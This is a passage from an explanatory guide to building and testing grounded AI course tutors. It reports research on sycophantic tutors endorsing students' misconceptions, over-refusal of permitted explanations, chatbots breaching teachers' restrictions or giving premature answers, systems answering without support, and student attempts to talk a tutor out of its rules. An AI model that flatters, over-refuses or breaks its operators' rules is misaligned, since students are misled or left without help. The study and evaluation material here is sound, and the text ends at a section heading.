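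Shapiro and Lindemann found a similar problem in CourseChat. Some of their fixed test cases began with a wrong answer from the assistant. The current model didn't correct an earlier pricing mistake, even though it had course passages to work from. The larger model they tried corrected that mistake but lost track of an earlier example in another conversation.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested the cause more directly by varying the number of errors in a model's earlier turns. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. The effect grew with model size in models that answer without reasoning first. The experiment used a task with many steps, so it doesn't give a rate for tutoring, but it shows that past errors can cause new ones.

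Models can make more unsupported claims as a conversation goes on, even when asked for citations at every turn. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) found this in *HalluHard*, which tested conversations about law, research, medicine and programming, and they attribute it to early errors carrying over. Even the best configuration, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, had an error rate of about 30%. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which used real patients' questions, GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 out of 100 on first questions to 59.0 on later ones. Some of that drop may be because a patient's follow-up can be harder than the first question.

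One remedy is to give the model less of its own text. Huang and colleagues replaced each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary, and a judge model often rated the resulting answers at least as highly as those written with the full history. Removing the replies but keeping the user's messages lowered quality a little, while removing the whole history lowered it a lot. These were general conversations, and a tutoring session may depend more on what came before. If a student asks about "your second example", the model needs that reply in full. A summary can also preserve a mistake, so the tutor still needs a fresh search for each question and an instruction to take facts only from the passages.

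The citation check also has to handle page numbers copied from earlier replies. A model can cite "p. 212" again when the latest search hasn't returned that page. The software should then either reject the citation or fetch the page again and compare it with the new claim.

### How well rules last

*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) simulated 1,400 conversations of 50 turns each, in which the user set rules about the form of the replies, such as a limit of 100 words. With a single rule from the start, the share of replies that followed it fell by an average of 26% between the first turn and the last. When the user added rules over time, up to three, the share that followed all of them fell by 63%. For the best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the share fell by up to 12% in the simpler conditions and 40% when rules accumulated.

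Those rules came from the user and mostly concerned style, and the test didn't include the strongest current models, so we can't use the results to predict how often a tutor would fail to cite a page. They suggest that a long list of rules is harder to keep following than a short one. When the user replaced an old rule with a new one, accuracy returned to its starting level, then fell faster than before. Repeating the tutor's rules during the conversation might also restore accuracy, but SEQUOR didn't test that.

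Models can also break rules they can recite. Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, had seven models write research plans within fixed limits. Over six turns, a simulated user kept asking for improvements, such as adding another component. When asked separately to restate the limits, the models did so almost perfectly. Yet with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, the final plan strayed from at least one limit in 7.9% of GPT-5.4's runs and 93.4% of Llama 3.3 70B's. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the range was 42.1% to 98.7%.

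In most of the failures Opus found, the plan stretched a limit, and only a few were clear violations. But human raters found at least one violation in 36.6% of the plans written under pressure, compared with 7.7% of those written in a single turn. Reminding the models of the limits partway through helped only some of them.

A student can put similar pressure on a tutor without meaning to. She asks for a hint, then a clearer hint, then the first step. Each request seems reasonable, but by continuing this way she can get the whole solution. Asking the tutor to list its rules won't show whether it would stop before that point.

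### When a student's request conflicts with the teacher's rules

*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) presents examples for training models to put a developer's instructions above a user's, and explains why such training is difficult. A model may fail because it ranked the instructions wrongly or because it can't follow that kind of instruction, and these causes are easy to confuse. It may also learn to refuse too much, since a refusal rarely breaks the developer's rules.

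OpenAI reports that after this training, GPT-5 Mini's score rose from 0.96 to 0.99 on a test of attempts to make a tutor break its instructions, and from 0.83 to 0.95 on a broader test of conflicts between developer and user. Needless refusals became rarer on one test and stayed about the same on another, but a preference score fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

Adding a reminder to the system prompt helps less. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) tested a line telling models to put the system message above everything else, and found only limited gains. Some students will try to talk a tutor out of its rules, for example by claiming permission they don't have or presenting homework as something else. Limits in code are safer here too. If the software never gives the model the answer key, no student can get the model to reveal it, although the model may still be able to solve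 the exercise.

### Students who insist or misquote the book

A student can get a wrong answer from a chatbot without trying to trick it, just by being sure that she is right. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, tested whether tutors give way to this pressure. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user at the expense of the truth.

The main test used 252 misconceptions from six subjects. In each conversation, a simulated student stated a misconception, the tutor replied, and the student pushed back in one of three ways. The table shows how often the tutor then endorsed the misconception or made its correction less clear.

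| How the student pushed back | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cited her notes, textbook or teacher | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| Asked the tutor not to tell her she was wrong | 18.1% | 8.9% |
| Used advanced terms that didn't fit the question | 7.7% | 17.9% |

When the student cited an authority, how confident she sounded made little difference. GPT-5.2, for example, gave way in 17.1% of the most hesitant cases and 16.3% of the most confident.

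The rates depend heavily on the judge. GPT-5.2 flagged none of its own replies, while Claude flagged 14.1% of them. Kasneci and Kasneci reviewed all 530 cases where the two judges disagreed and decided that the tutor had given way in 520. They also checked 98 replies that both judges had passed and overturned 10, so the true rates may be higher than those in the table. Language models wrote the misconceptions, and the test compared replies with the standard account of each subject, not with a supplied page.

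A grounded tutor has an advantage here because it can check the book. If the student names a page, the software can fetch it, and if she pastes a quotation, the software can search for the exact wording. A match means she has quoted the book correctly, although she may still have misunderstood it. If there is no match, she may have misremembered the sentence or taken it from another edition or a handout.

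A claim about the student's own notes is harder to check. A good reply would quote the definition on page 212 and add, "I can't see your notes. Could you paste the sentence from them?" She may have shortened the definition in her notes. Kasneci and Kasneci accept that a tutor should sometimes defer to a teacher's conventions. If her notes give a cut-off of 0.01 and the book uses 0.05, the teacher may well have chosen 0.01, so the tutor should report the difference and suggest that she ask the teacher.

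Students can also be right when the tutor is wrong. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) describes how a model's early misreading of a task can keep influencing its replies after the user has given enough information to correct it. A tutor that has assumed there are two separate groups of patients might keep assuming this after the student explains that she measured the same patients twice. Rosenthal and colleagues also found that models did worse on replies to users who disagreed with an answer or hadn't understood it than on replies to ordinary follow-ups.

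The system prompt therefore has to discourage both giving way and digging in: *If the student disagrees, check the passages again. Change your answer if she gives a reason or a passage that shows you were wrong, and tell her what you are correcting. Don't change it just because she repeats the claim or is upset.*

### When hints conflict with citations

Many teachers also want a tutor to give a hint before an answer, or to ask what the student has tried. These rules can conflict with the ones on citation and scope. Suppose the homework asks students to explain p = 0.03 in their own words. The citation rule requires a link to page 212, but that page contains the definition, which gives away much of the answer. An example about an invented drug trial would be a better hint, but a strict scope rule forbids it.

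Questions can also contain claims that need a source, and these are easier to miss. For example, "Since 0.03 is below the cut-off of 0.05, what can you conclude?" includes a claim about the course's cut-off. If the software checks only statements, that claim will reach the student without a source.

A hint rule can also spread to questions it wasn't meant for. A student who asks which page covers p-values needs a page number, and a series of guiding questions would waste her time. The developer can avoid much of this by stating which rule applies when:

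*If the student asks what the book says or where to find something, answer and cite the page. If she is working on an exercise, ask what she has tried, then give one hint. Cite the page after she has made an attempt. If two hints don't help, explain the idea and cite the page, but leave the exercise for her to finish. Never tell her that the book lacks an answer when you are holding it back.*

Software can count hints, record whether the student has attempted the exercise, and send the model only the instruction for the current stage. The model then has fewer competing rules to follow.

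### EduWild's 900 conversations

*EduWild* (2026) provides the best evidence of how such chatbots behave in ordinary use. Liu, Xiao and colleagues collected 1,726 conversations with 217 chatbots that 85 educators had built during a course on AI in education. The educators wrote the system prompts on Playlab, a platform that requires no programming. Only 35 of the chatbots had users who reached them through a shared link, and the analysis covers 900 conversations with those users, mostly college students. Thirty-two of these 35 chatbots had at least one attached file, such as a syllabus or a textbook.

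The researchers compared each conversation with the teacher's own instructions, using 29 failure codes in four groups:

| Group | Codes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 7 | The chatbot grades an essay by general standards and ignores the attached rubric |
| Workflow | 9 | The chatbot skips a closing summary that the teacher required |
| Diagnostic | 6 | The chatbot repeats an explanation after the student says she doesn't understand it |
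| Pedagogical | 7 | The chatbot gives a full solution before the student has tried |

Two of the researchers separately coded 45 conversations, and their agreement was 0.71 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when two people always agree. They then settled their differences and refined the code definitions. A judge model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reached 0.85 against the agreed labels and then coded the remaining conversations. That is good agreement, but the researchers had refined the definitions on the same 45 conversations, and a single figure for all 29 codes can be high even when agreement on the rare ones is poor.

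The most common failure was skipping a step in the teacher's workflow, which the chatbot did in 53.8% of conversations. In 33.4%, it never explained what it could do. In 27.1%, it gave too much information at once, and in 21.1% it asked several questions at once, most of which went unanswered. In 16.6%, it did something the teacher had explicitly forbidden, and in 10.1% it gave incorrect content.

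No other code passed 10%, so ignoring the supplied material and over-refusal were both less common than incorrect content. In the codebook's example of over-refusal, which would fit the statistics tutor exactly, the teacher allows the chatbot to explain concepts, but it refuses to explain what a p-value is because it "cannot give answers". The rate for ignored material may be too low, because Liu and colleagues don't describe giving the judge the text of the attached files, and without that text a judge could easily miss a misread page.

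The overall rates also depend on a few busy chatbots, since five supplied 56.4% of the conversations. Premature answers appeared in 8.6% of all conversations, but most of those conversations were with one physics tutor, which answered prematurely in about 54% of its 113 conversations.

The median conversation had seven messages, far fewer than in SEQUOR's simulations, so many of the chatbots must have stopped following the teacher's plan within the first few replies. Forgetting over dozens of turns therefore can't be the main explanation for these failures.

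### A wrapper around the teacher's prompt

Liu and colleagues then built a wrapper, a set of extra prompts that surrounds the teacher's prompt without changing it. The wrapper targets the six failures that occurred in more than 10% of conversations.

Before the conversation starts, the model reads the teacher's prompt and lists what the student should do. It must support each item with an exact quotation from the prompt, and the software checks that the quotation appears there. The model also writes a short welcome that explains its role. For each later reply, it receives the teacher's prompt, the list of student tasks, the conversation so far and six instructions, one for each failure. One instruction limits it to a single question or task per reply. Another requires it to respect the teacher's restrictions without inventing new ones. If the list and the teacher's prompt conflict, the prompt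 takes priority.

The researchers tested the wrapper on the ten busiest chatbots with 200 US college students. They randomly assigned half the students to the original version and half to the wrapped one. Each student played the role of someone in the course and chatted for at least three minutes. The same judge model scored both versions.

| Share of conversations with the failure | Original | With wrapper |
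|---|---|---|
| Skipped workflow step | 43.9% | 32.2% |
| No explanation of the chatbot's role | 6.9% | 0.9% |
| Too much information at once | 39.7% | 7.6% |
| Several questions at once | 27.7% | 1.1% |
| Breached restriction | 12.1% | 5.0% |
| Incorrect content | 10.3% | 2.1% |
| Premature answer (not a target) | 6.0% | 9.8% |

The average number of target failures per conversation fell from 1.406 to 0.489. The clearest gains were in the amount of information and the number of questions, which a model can control within a single reply. Following a workflow takes several replies, and the wrapped chatbots still skipped a step in nearly a third of conversations. The wrapper relies on the model to infer from the conversation which steps the student has completed. Software that records each step might do better, at least for a simple sequence.

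Premature answers became more common, while needless guiding questions fell from 17.5% to 0.8%. Liu and colleagues think the instructions against too many questions pushed the chatbots towards answering sooner. With 100 conversations in each group, the rise in premature answers could also be due to chance. A teacher who wants the chatbot to give hints first should still check for premature answers before using a similar wrapper.

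The wrapper probably performed better in the trial than it would in ordinary use. The wrapper's instructions describe the same six failures as the judge's codes, so they give the model almost exactly the criteria the judge applies. The students were also paid to play a role and had no grade or deadline of their own. The trial didn't measure whether they learned anything.

For a grounded tutor, the trial's most important limit is that the reference implementation gave the model only the names of the attached files, in both versions, and none of their text. The trial therefore doesn't test grounding in the files' contents, and it can't show whether the wrapper would stop a tutor from misreading a page. Four of the ten chatbots answered questions about a syllabus, and without its text the right reply to a question about a due date was often that the chatbot couldn't confirm it. The prompts included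 instructions never to claim to have read a file, and to suggest which file and keyword the student should look for. The fall in incorrect content from 10.3% to 2.1% may partly reflect better behavior when the text is missing.

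## Testing the tutor

To find out how often a tutor goes wrong, a developer needs a fixed set of questions with known correct replies, and has to run it again after every change. Trying out the tutor for ten minutes will show some good answers and perhaps a refusal, but not the error rate.

### Writing the questions

The set should contain five kinds of question. In this example, the statistics book covers the standard two-sample t-test but not Welch's t-test, a version for groups whose values vary by different amounts.

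| Kind | Question | Right reply |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable | "Why isn't 0.03 the chance that my drug doesn't work?" | Explains the definition and cites page 212 |
| Partly answerable | "What does a p-value assume, and how do I get one in Excel?" | Explains the assumption and admits that the search found nothing on Excel |
| Near-miss | "How do I run Welch's t-test?" | Declines, although the search returns several pages on t-tests |
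| Out-of-course | "Can you balance this chemical equation?" | Tells the student that this is outside the course |
| Mistaken premise | "Why does the book say a t-test needs 100 observations?" | Corrects the student, if the software has fetched the chapter on t-tests |

Near-miss questions deserve the most effort, because the search returns pages that look helpful. The only question that the Madrid course assistant should have refused but didn't was a near miss. Out-of-course questions are usually easier to decline, so a test set with many of them will overstate how well the tutor refuses.

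Students' own questions, with their typos and background stories, make better test questions than those a language model writes from a page, which tend to reuse the page's words. Two people should look for each answer in the book and note the page, the claims a good answer needs, and any condition it mustn't leave out.

A question that the text only partly answers needs a score for each part. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) wrote 30 cases, each pairing a three-part question with a text that covered one, two or all of the parts. Without an instruction to stay within the text, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims on 71% of the uncovered parts, and Llama 3.1 8B on 90%. Adding one sentence that told the models to answer only from the text and admit any gap cut these rates to 0% and 6%.

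Most of the remaining errors were in the covered parts, where the models overstated the text. For example, "Most programmes require 6.5" became "the score needed is 6.5". A statistics tutor makes the same mistake if the book says that 30 observations are usually enough and the tutor drops "usually". A single mark for the whole question would have hidden these errors.

### Removing a passage

A developer can make an answerable question unanswerable by deleting the page that contains the answer from a test copy of the book. The question's wording stays the same, so any change in the tutor's reply must come from the missing page or from chance variation between runs.

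However, textbooks repeat information. The definition of a p-value may also appear in the glossary, the chapter summary and the solution to an exercise. *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (Kochergin and Konovalov, 2026) measured this problem in conversations where each question came with a list of passages known to answer it. When the search found none of the listed passages, the retrieved text still contained the answer in 28% of cases with the weakest search method and 72% with the strongest. For a question about why glucose meters detect only glucose, the search missed the listed document but found another that explained the enzyme responsible.

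An evaluator who assumed that deleting a page made a question unanswerable would penalise a tutor for answering it correctly from another passage. When Kochergin and Konovalov judged the retrieved text by its content instead, 75 of 258 comparisons between systems or settings changed direction or statistical significance. After deleting a page, the evaluator therefore has to search the test copy for the answer and read the passages the tutor would receive.

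*Unanswerability Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024) automates this check. A model answers the question from the six closest passages, and the software rejects the question if the reply matches the known answer. But a model that knows the answer from training can give it even when the passages don't contain it. The check would then discard questions on topics the model knows well, where a tutor is most likely to break its first rule.

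The rest of the book should stay in place, because a failed search returns related text, and random text is a poor substitute for that. Wen, Howe and Wang (2024), in *Characterizing LLM Abstention Behavior in Science QA with Context Perturbations*, took questions that GPT-4o could answer from a Wikipedia passage. The model declined 40% of them when they removed the passage and all of them when they substituted a random one. DeclineCraft later found that newer models, too, decline less often when the passages closely match the question. The test should also include yes-or-no questions, because on one set of these GPT-4o declined 46% with no passage and none with a random one.

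### Scoring each step

One mark per reply doesn't tell the developer what to repair. Four separate scores do:

| Step | What to record |
|---|---|
| Search | Whether the passages sent to the model contained the answer |
| Answer | Whether it made the required claims, with their conditions, and nothing false |
| Citation | Precision and recall |
| Refusal | Whether the tutor declined, and whether it gave the right reason |

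When the tutor refuses a question that the reference text answers, the problem is in the search if the page with the answer never reached the model, and in the prompt or the model if it did. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) traced a commercial system's failures this way. In pilot runs, the retrieved text contained the answer in a third of the failures, so better search couldn't have fixed those.

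Scoring refusals requires more than two categories, because a tutor can decline a question and then answer it anyway. *MARO* (2026), a study of question answering over Korean policy reports, puts such replies in a separate category. Whether they count as failures depends on whether the teacher allows material from outside the reference text if it is labelled as such.

The scoring software also needs testing. In a trial run, Do Rosario and colleagues found that their program for recognising refusals was failing without an error message and would have counted every refusal as a wrong answer. Running the software on a few replies whose correct scores are obvious will catch such faults before the real test.

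### Working out the error rates

Suppose the test has 70 answerable and 30 unanswerable questions. It excludes partly answerable questions and those with mistaken premises, which need their own scores. The tutor answers 63 of the answerable questions, 57 of them correctly. It also answers 6 of the unanswerable ones. Those 6 answers count as wrong even if they are true, because they can't have come from the book.

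over-refusal = 7 / 70 = 10%

missed refusal = 6 / 30 = 20%

share of given answers that are right = 57 / (63 + 6) = 83%

The last figure depends on the mix of questions. Suppose only a tenth of students' real questions are unanswerable. Out of 1,000 questions, the tutor would answer 810 of the 900 answerable ones, about 733 of them correctly, and 20 of the 100 unanswerable ones. The share of right answers would be 733 / 830, or 88%, with no change to the tutor. The developer should still make more than a tenth of the test questions unanswerable, so that there are enough to measure missed refusals, and then reweight the results to match the real mix.

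Counting only right answers rewards guessing. A second version of the tutor that never declined and got 63 of the 70 answerable questions right would beat the first version by 63 to 57, even though it also answered all 30 questions that it should have declined. Instead, Do Rosario and colleagues give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a refusal and −4 for a wrong answer. Under this rule, answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 80%. The first version scores 57 − 4 × 12 = 9, and the second 63 − 4 × 37 = −85. This score can't replace the two error rates, because a needless refusal and a correct one both score 0.

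Do Rosario and colleagues used the rule to compare three commercial systems on 1,000 factual questions. All three work for CustomGPT.ai, which sells one of the systems. They collected a web page for each question, and 18 of the pages turned out not to contain the answer. They kept those 18 questions as a test of refusal and asked each three times:

| System | Right, of answers given | Answered despite missing text |
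|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-5.4) | 98.0% | 22.2% |
| CustomGPT.ai (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 97.5% | 16.7% |
| Google (Gemini 3 Flash) | 97.0% | 98.1% |

The systems look interchangeable in the first column. Google's system answered 53 of the 54 unanswerable trials, and 33 of those answers were factually correct, so it would have gained credit on an ordinary accuracy score for ignoring the supplied text. The prompts weren't identical, but the OpenAI and Google systems both had an explicit instruction to decline, which makes the Google result more striking.

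### What a small test can support

An observed rate is only an estimate of how the tutor would do on many similar questions. A 95% confidence interval gives a range around it, calculated by a method that captures the true rate about 95% of the time. For a rate p from n questions, the Wilson interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The Wilson interval works better than the simplest textbook formula when the sample is small or the proportion is close to 0 or 1. The Madrid assistant correctly declined seven of eight questions, or 87.5%, which gives a 95% interval from about 53% to 98%. The assistant could therefore decline nearly every question it should, or miss almost half of them.

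| Result | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 7 needless refusals out of 70 | 10% | 5% to 19% |
| 6 missed refusals out of 30 | 20% | 10% to 37% |
| 0 missed refusals out of 30 | 0% | 0% to 11% |
| 60 missed refusals out of 300 | 20% | 16% to 25% |

Repeating a question adds less information than writing a new one, because a system tends to respond the same way each time. Do Rosario and colleagues asked 18 questions three times each and treated them as 54 separate trials, which gave an interval of 9% to 29% for CustomGPT.ai's missed refusals. Counting each question once gives 3 out of 18, and an interval of 6% to 39%. The researchers accept that the test can't separate CustomGPT.ai from OpenAI, but Google's result is far outside both intervals.

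To compare two versions of a tutor, the developer should give both the same questions and look only at those where the outcome changed. Suppose a new prompt fixes three missed refusals and causes none. If the prompt made no real difference, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of all three going the same way would be 2 × (1/2)³ = 0.25, so this is weak evidence of an improvement. For six changes in the same direction, the chance would be 0.03.

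### Conversations and repeated runs

The test set needs some scripted conversations, because single questions miss the failures that build up over several turns. In a script, the student might ask "Why?", insist on a misconception after the tutor corrects her, or ask three questions that the book answers and then one about Welch's t-test, which it doesn't cover. Another script can begin with a wrong reply from the tutor, to test whether the tutor corrects itself.

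A second model can play the student and, unlike a script, react to what the tutor writes. Jain, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Tutoring for Algorithm Tracing and Problem-Solving in AI Education*, did this with KITE, a tutor for an introductory AI course. Llama 3.1 70B answered a question, received KITE's feedback and revised its answer. Experts found that 24 of the 27 answers that weren't already correct had improved. Jain and colleagues point out that real students may respond quite differently. The method is better for finding faulty feedback than for estimating how much students will gain.

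Testers should run each question several times, even at temperature 0, the setting that makes a model's output most predictable. In Mohammadi's early tests at that setting, one case produced the same verdicts in nine of ten runs, but all three runs six days later produced the opposite answer.

The developer should rerun all the tests after changing the model, prompt, edition of the book or search settings. They should record the exact model version and test the tutor with the settings that students will get. For example, KITE is designed to send the model eight passages, but Jain and colleagues report using five in part of their evaluation. It also helps to set some questions aside while adjusting the prompt, because a change can improve the tutor's answers to familiar questions without improving its answers to new ones.

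### How automatic groundedness scores work

Reading hundreds of replies takes time, so many developers use automatic scores. The best-known come from Ragas, an open-source library. Ragas' *Faithfulness*, the documentation page for its groundedness score, gives the formula:

faithfulness = claims supported by the retrieved text / all claims in the answer

A judge model splits the tutor's answer into claims and checks each against the retrieved passages. If the tutor defines a p-value correctly but adds that p = 0.03 means a 3% chance that the null hypothesis is true, one of its two claims is supported and the answer scores 0.5.

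The faithfulness score can't detect a bad search, an error in the textbook or a missing condition. *Automated Call for Action* (2026) points out that an answer based on the wrong passage can still count as faithful.

Correct refusals can lower a Ragas score. Mohammadi ran Ragas on 20 responses. All scored below 1, including five that Mohammadi had judged free of unsupported claims, and no cut-off score separated the good responses from the bad. Ragas had counted advice, arithmetic on supplied figures and "I don't have that information" as unsupported.

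### The "hallucination-free" Moodle assistant

In *From Surface Learning to Deep Understanding*, Ostrowska, Kukla and colleagues (2026) describe an assistant for Moodle, an online course platform. They write that the assistant delivers "hallucination-free education" and cite Ragas faithfulness scores of up to 0.97.

A score of 0.97 means the judge still found about 3% of claims unsupported. If answers averaged five claims each, up to 15 in 100 answers would contain an unsupported claim. The 0.97 also comes from the best settings for science and technology courses. When Ostrowska and colleagues compared the assistant's three ways of responding, the highest faithfulness score was 0.92, for quick factual answers. At five claims per answer, that would leave an unsupported claim in up to 40 in 100 answers.

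Ostrowska and colleagues also asked 18 people, mostly students, to try the assistant. These users rated its resistance to hallucinations at 4.44 out of 5, which the researchers take as confirmation that it kept to the teachers' materials. But students don't notice a false claim that convinces them, so these ratings measure trust more than accuracy. The evaluation also includes no results for questions that the course materials don't answer. The scores suggest that most of what the assistant writes is grounded, but they don't justify calling it "hallucination-free".

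### KITE's high and low scores

Jain and colleagues scored KITE's answers to 58 factual and conceptual questions with several Ragas measures, using GPT-4o mini as the judge:

| Measure | What it compares | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Context relevance | Retrieved passages with the question | 0.94 |
| Faithfulness | Answer with the retrieved passages | 0.85 |
| Answer relevance | Answer with the question | 0.76 |
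| Answer similarity | Answer with the instructor's answer, by embeddings | 0.76 |
| Factual correctness | Answer with the instructor's answer, claim by claim | 0.45 |

The gap between 0.85 and 0.45 could mean that KITE often gave grounded answers that were wrong or incomplete. It could also come from the way Ragas calculates factual correctness:

2 × matching claims / (2 × matching claims + extra claims + missing claims)

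Suppose an instructor's answer has four claims. The tutor makes three of them and adds five true ones, such as steps in an example. The score is 6 / (6 + 5 + 1) = 0.5, although the tutor wrote nothing false.

Jain and colleagues favor this second explanation but acknowledge that their evaluation can't identify the cause. They instead treat answer similarity as the main sign of quality, which is risky because a wrong definition of a p-value, such as "the probability that the null hypothesis is true", could score as very similar to the correct one. An instructor could have settled the question by reading the 58 answers.

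### Why relevance scores punish correct refusals

Ragas' *Response Relevancy* describes a score for how relevant an answer is to the question. A model reads the answer and writes three questions that the answer might be responding to, and the software averages the cosine similarity between these and the real question. The score doesn't measure whether the answer is true.

A refusal gives the model little to work from, and some versions of the relevancy metric penalise it outright. The prompt in GeneNetwork's *Answer Relevancy* lists "I don't know" as an example of a noncommittal answer. AutoRAG-Research's *Response Relevancy*, which copies the Ragas method, sets the score to 0 if the model flags every attempt as noncommittal. The judge prompt in Langfuse's *Answer relevance evaluation for LLM applications* counts a refusal as not relevant "even if refusing was appropriate".

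This can make a worse tutor look better. If every answer in the test of 100 questions scored 0.9 for relevance and every refusal scored 0, the tutor's 69 answers would give it an average of 0.62. If it also answered every unanswerable question it now declines, it would give 93 answers and average 0.84. The Langfuse prompt also records whether each reply is a refusal, so a developer can leave refusals out of the average and score them separately.

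Tutors that ask questions have the same problem. The Moodle assistant's Socratic mode, which guides students with questions instead of answers, scored low on relevance. Ostrowska and colleagues reasonably attribute this to the design of the mode.

### Whether a metric works on a different dataset

A metric that works well on one kind of answer may fail on another. In *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026) tested eight automatic metrics on answers that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by their sources. They report each metric's AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen supported answer higher than a randomly chosen unsupported one. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

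| Scorer | Short answers (AttributedQA) | Long answers (LFQA) | Long answers with short quotations (HAGRID) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General entailment model | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| BERTScore | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| MiniCheck | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Word overlap | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.75 |

The entailment model, which predicts whether one text follows from another, was the best of the eight on the short answers and close to useless on LFQA. Long answers alone can't explain this, since it was also the best on HAGRID. MiniCheck, which was built to check claims against documents, was the most consistent, but it wasn't the best on any of the three.

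Ding and colleagues also tried choosing the scorer with the best average on three datasets and using it on a fourth. On average, its AUROC was 0.17 below that of the best scorer for the fourth. A developer therefore has to try several scorers on labelled answers from the tutor, rather than pick one from a published ranking.

A judge model, Claude Opus 4.8, avoided the collapse on LFQA, with an AUROC between 0.73 and 0.92 on the four main datasets. But it cost about 100 times as much to run and returned no usable score for 15% of the answers.

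### Checking the judge against people

A judge can agree with people most of the time and still miss every bad answer. In the worked example, 57 of the 63 answers to answerable questions were right, so a judge that passed all 63 would agree with a careful human on 90% of them while catching none of the six errors. The developer needs to know what share of bad answers the judge catches and what share of good ones it rejects.

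Published agreement figures often don't settle this. *ragR* (2026), which implements Ragas in the programming language R, reports 90–93% agreement with people on faithfulness. In *The Coverage Illusion* (2026), people gave 100 answers an average faithfulness of 4.78 out of 5 and the judge gave 4.82, but their scores for individual answers had a correlation of only 0.59 because nearly all the scores were close to the top. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) is more reassuring. Its 50 scores were more spread out, and the judge's correlation with each of two people was above 0.77, compared with 0.96 between the two people.

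Subtle errors are the hardest to judge. Mohammadi labelled 30 parts of answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed with 20 of the labels and Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 22. Most disagreements were about whether an answer had slightly overstated the text. On rereading, Mohammadi found mistakes in both the hand labels and the models' verdicts.

The choice of judge also changed which model scored higher. Without an instruction to stay within the text, Haiku handled 54% of parts correctly and Llama 3.1 8B handled 44%, as judged by Haiku. When Sonnet judged the same replies, the figures were 30% for Haiku and 32% for Llama.

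*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 judges on pairs of conversations about a document, with a single flaw planted in one conversation in each pair. The judge had to pick the better conversation, find the faulty turn and name the type of flaw. Weaker judges labelled flaws as "unnecessary refusal" far too rarely and as "evasion" far too often, so they could understate how often a tutor refuses unnecessarily.

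Some models were also better at judging test conversations they had written themselves. GPT-5.5 ranked second as a judge of its own conversations and seventh on those written by Claude Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 ranked third on its own conversations and eleventh on GPT-5.5's. A developer should therefore avoid using the same model, or models from the same family, as both tutor and judge.

To check a judge, two people can label about 100 of the tutor's replies without seeing the judge's verdicts. If only a few replies contain errors, the developer can add more errors by editing good replies, for example by deleting "if the null hypothesis is true" from the definition. The edits should resemble the tutor's real mistakes, as with the cut-off for a citation checker. A new judge or scoring rule requires another check.

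### Reading the logs after release

Real students will ask questions that the test didn't include, so the software should store each question with the search query, the retrieved passages, the answer, and the versions of the model, prompt and book. Without the passages, a reviewer can't tell whether a wrong answer came from a failed search or a misread passage. Students may reveal personal details, so the school should tell them who can read the logs and remove names before sharing the logs with a developer.

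The reviewer needs a random sample to measure how often each error occurs, and a second sample of refusals, complaints and replies that failed an automatic check to find causes more quickly. The second sample can't give an error rate because problems are far more common in it than usual.

The random sample also gives an estimate of the share of questions that are unanswerable, which was previously a guess. If 20 of 200 real questions are unanswerable, the Wilson interval for that share is about 7% to 15%. With the worked example's error rates, between 87% and 89% of the answers given would then be right. The developer can therefore stop refining the mix of questions and work on the 20% missed-refusal rate, which was measured on only 30 questions. Any unanswerable questions from the logs can be added to the next test.

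## What grounding does for students

A fixed set of test questions can show that a tutor's answers are well grounded, but only an experiment with students can show whether they check those answers or learn from them. To isolate the effect of grounding, researchers would have to compare two versions of a tutor that differ only in how closely they keep to the course text. Much of the evidence comes instead from trials that compare a chatbot with no chatbot, which measure the combined effect of everything the chatbot changes.

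### BLADE's quiz experiment

The University of Florida tested its course chatbot, BLADE, in fall 2025. Of about 200 students in the course, 85 volunteered to take three extra quizzes, each with about six multiple-choice questions. Jayaweera and colleagues randomly divided them into three groups. For each quiz, one group could use BLADE, another the course materials, and the third both. The groups swapped conditions between quizzes, so every student worked under all three. Proctoring software blocked everything else, including ChatGPT.

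Students could also ignore what they were given. A survey after each quiz asked what they had used:

| Available | Used only BLADE | Used only the materials | Used both | Used neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLADE | 48 | – | – | 37 |
| BLADE and the materials | 24 | 11 | 18 | 32 |
| The materials | – | 37 | – | 48 |

(The paper's chart puts 48 students in the "neither" group when both were available, but the row has to add up to 85.)

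When students had both BLADE and the materials, 24 of them (28.2%) used only BLADE and 12.9% used only the materials. Using only BLADE is sensible during a quiz, since searching lecture transcripts by hand takes longer. Some of those 24 may have read the excerpts that BLADE displays with its citations, but the experiment didn't record whether students opened a source or compared it with the answer.

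Average scores didn't differ significantly between the three assigned conditions. The experiment could easily have missed a modest effect, because each quiz had six questions, which made each question worth about 17 points out of 100. It also had no group with an ungrounded chatbot, so even a clear gain might have come from the conversation rather than the course text. Jayaweera and colleagues acknowledge this, and cite a 2024 study by Slade and colleagues as evidence that grounded tutors improve retention compared with no assistance but may lag behind stronger general models.

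### Why students who used both scored lower

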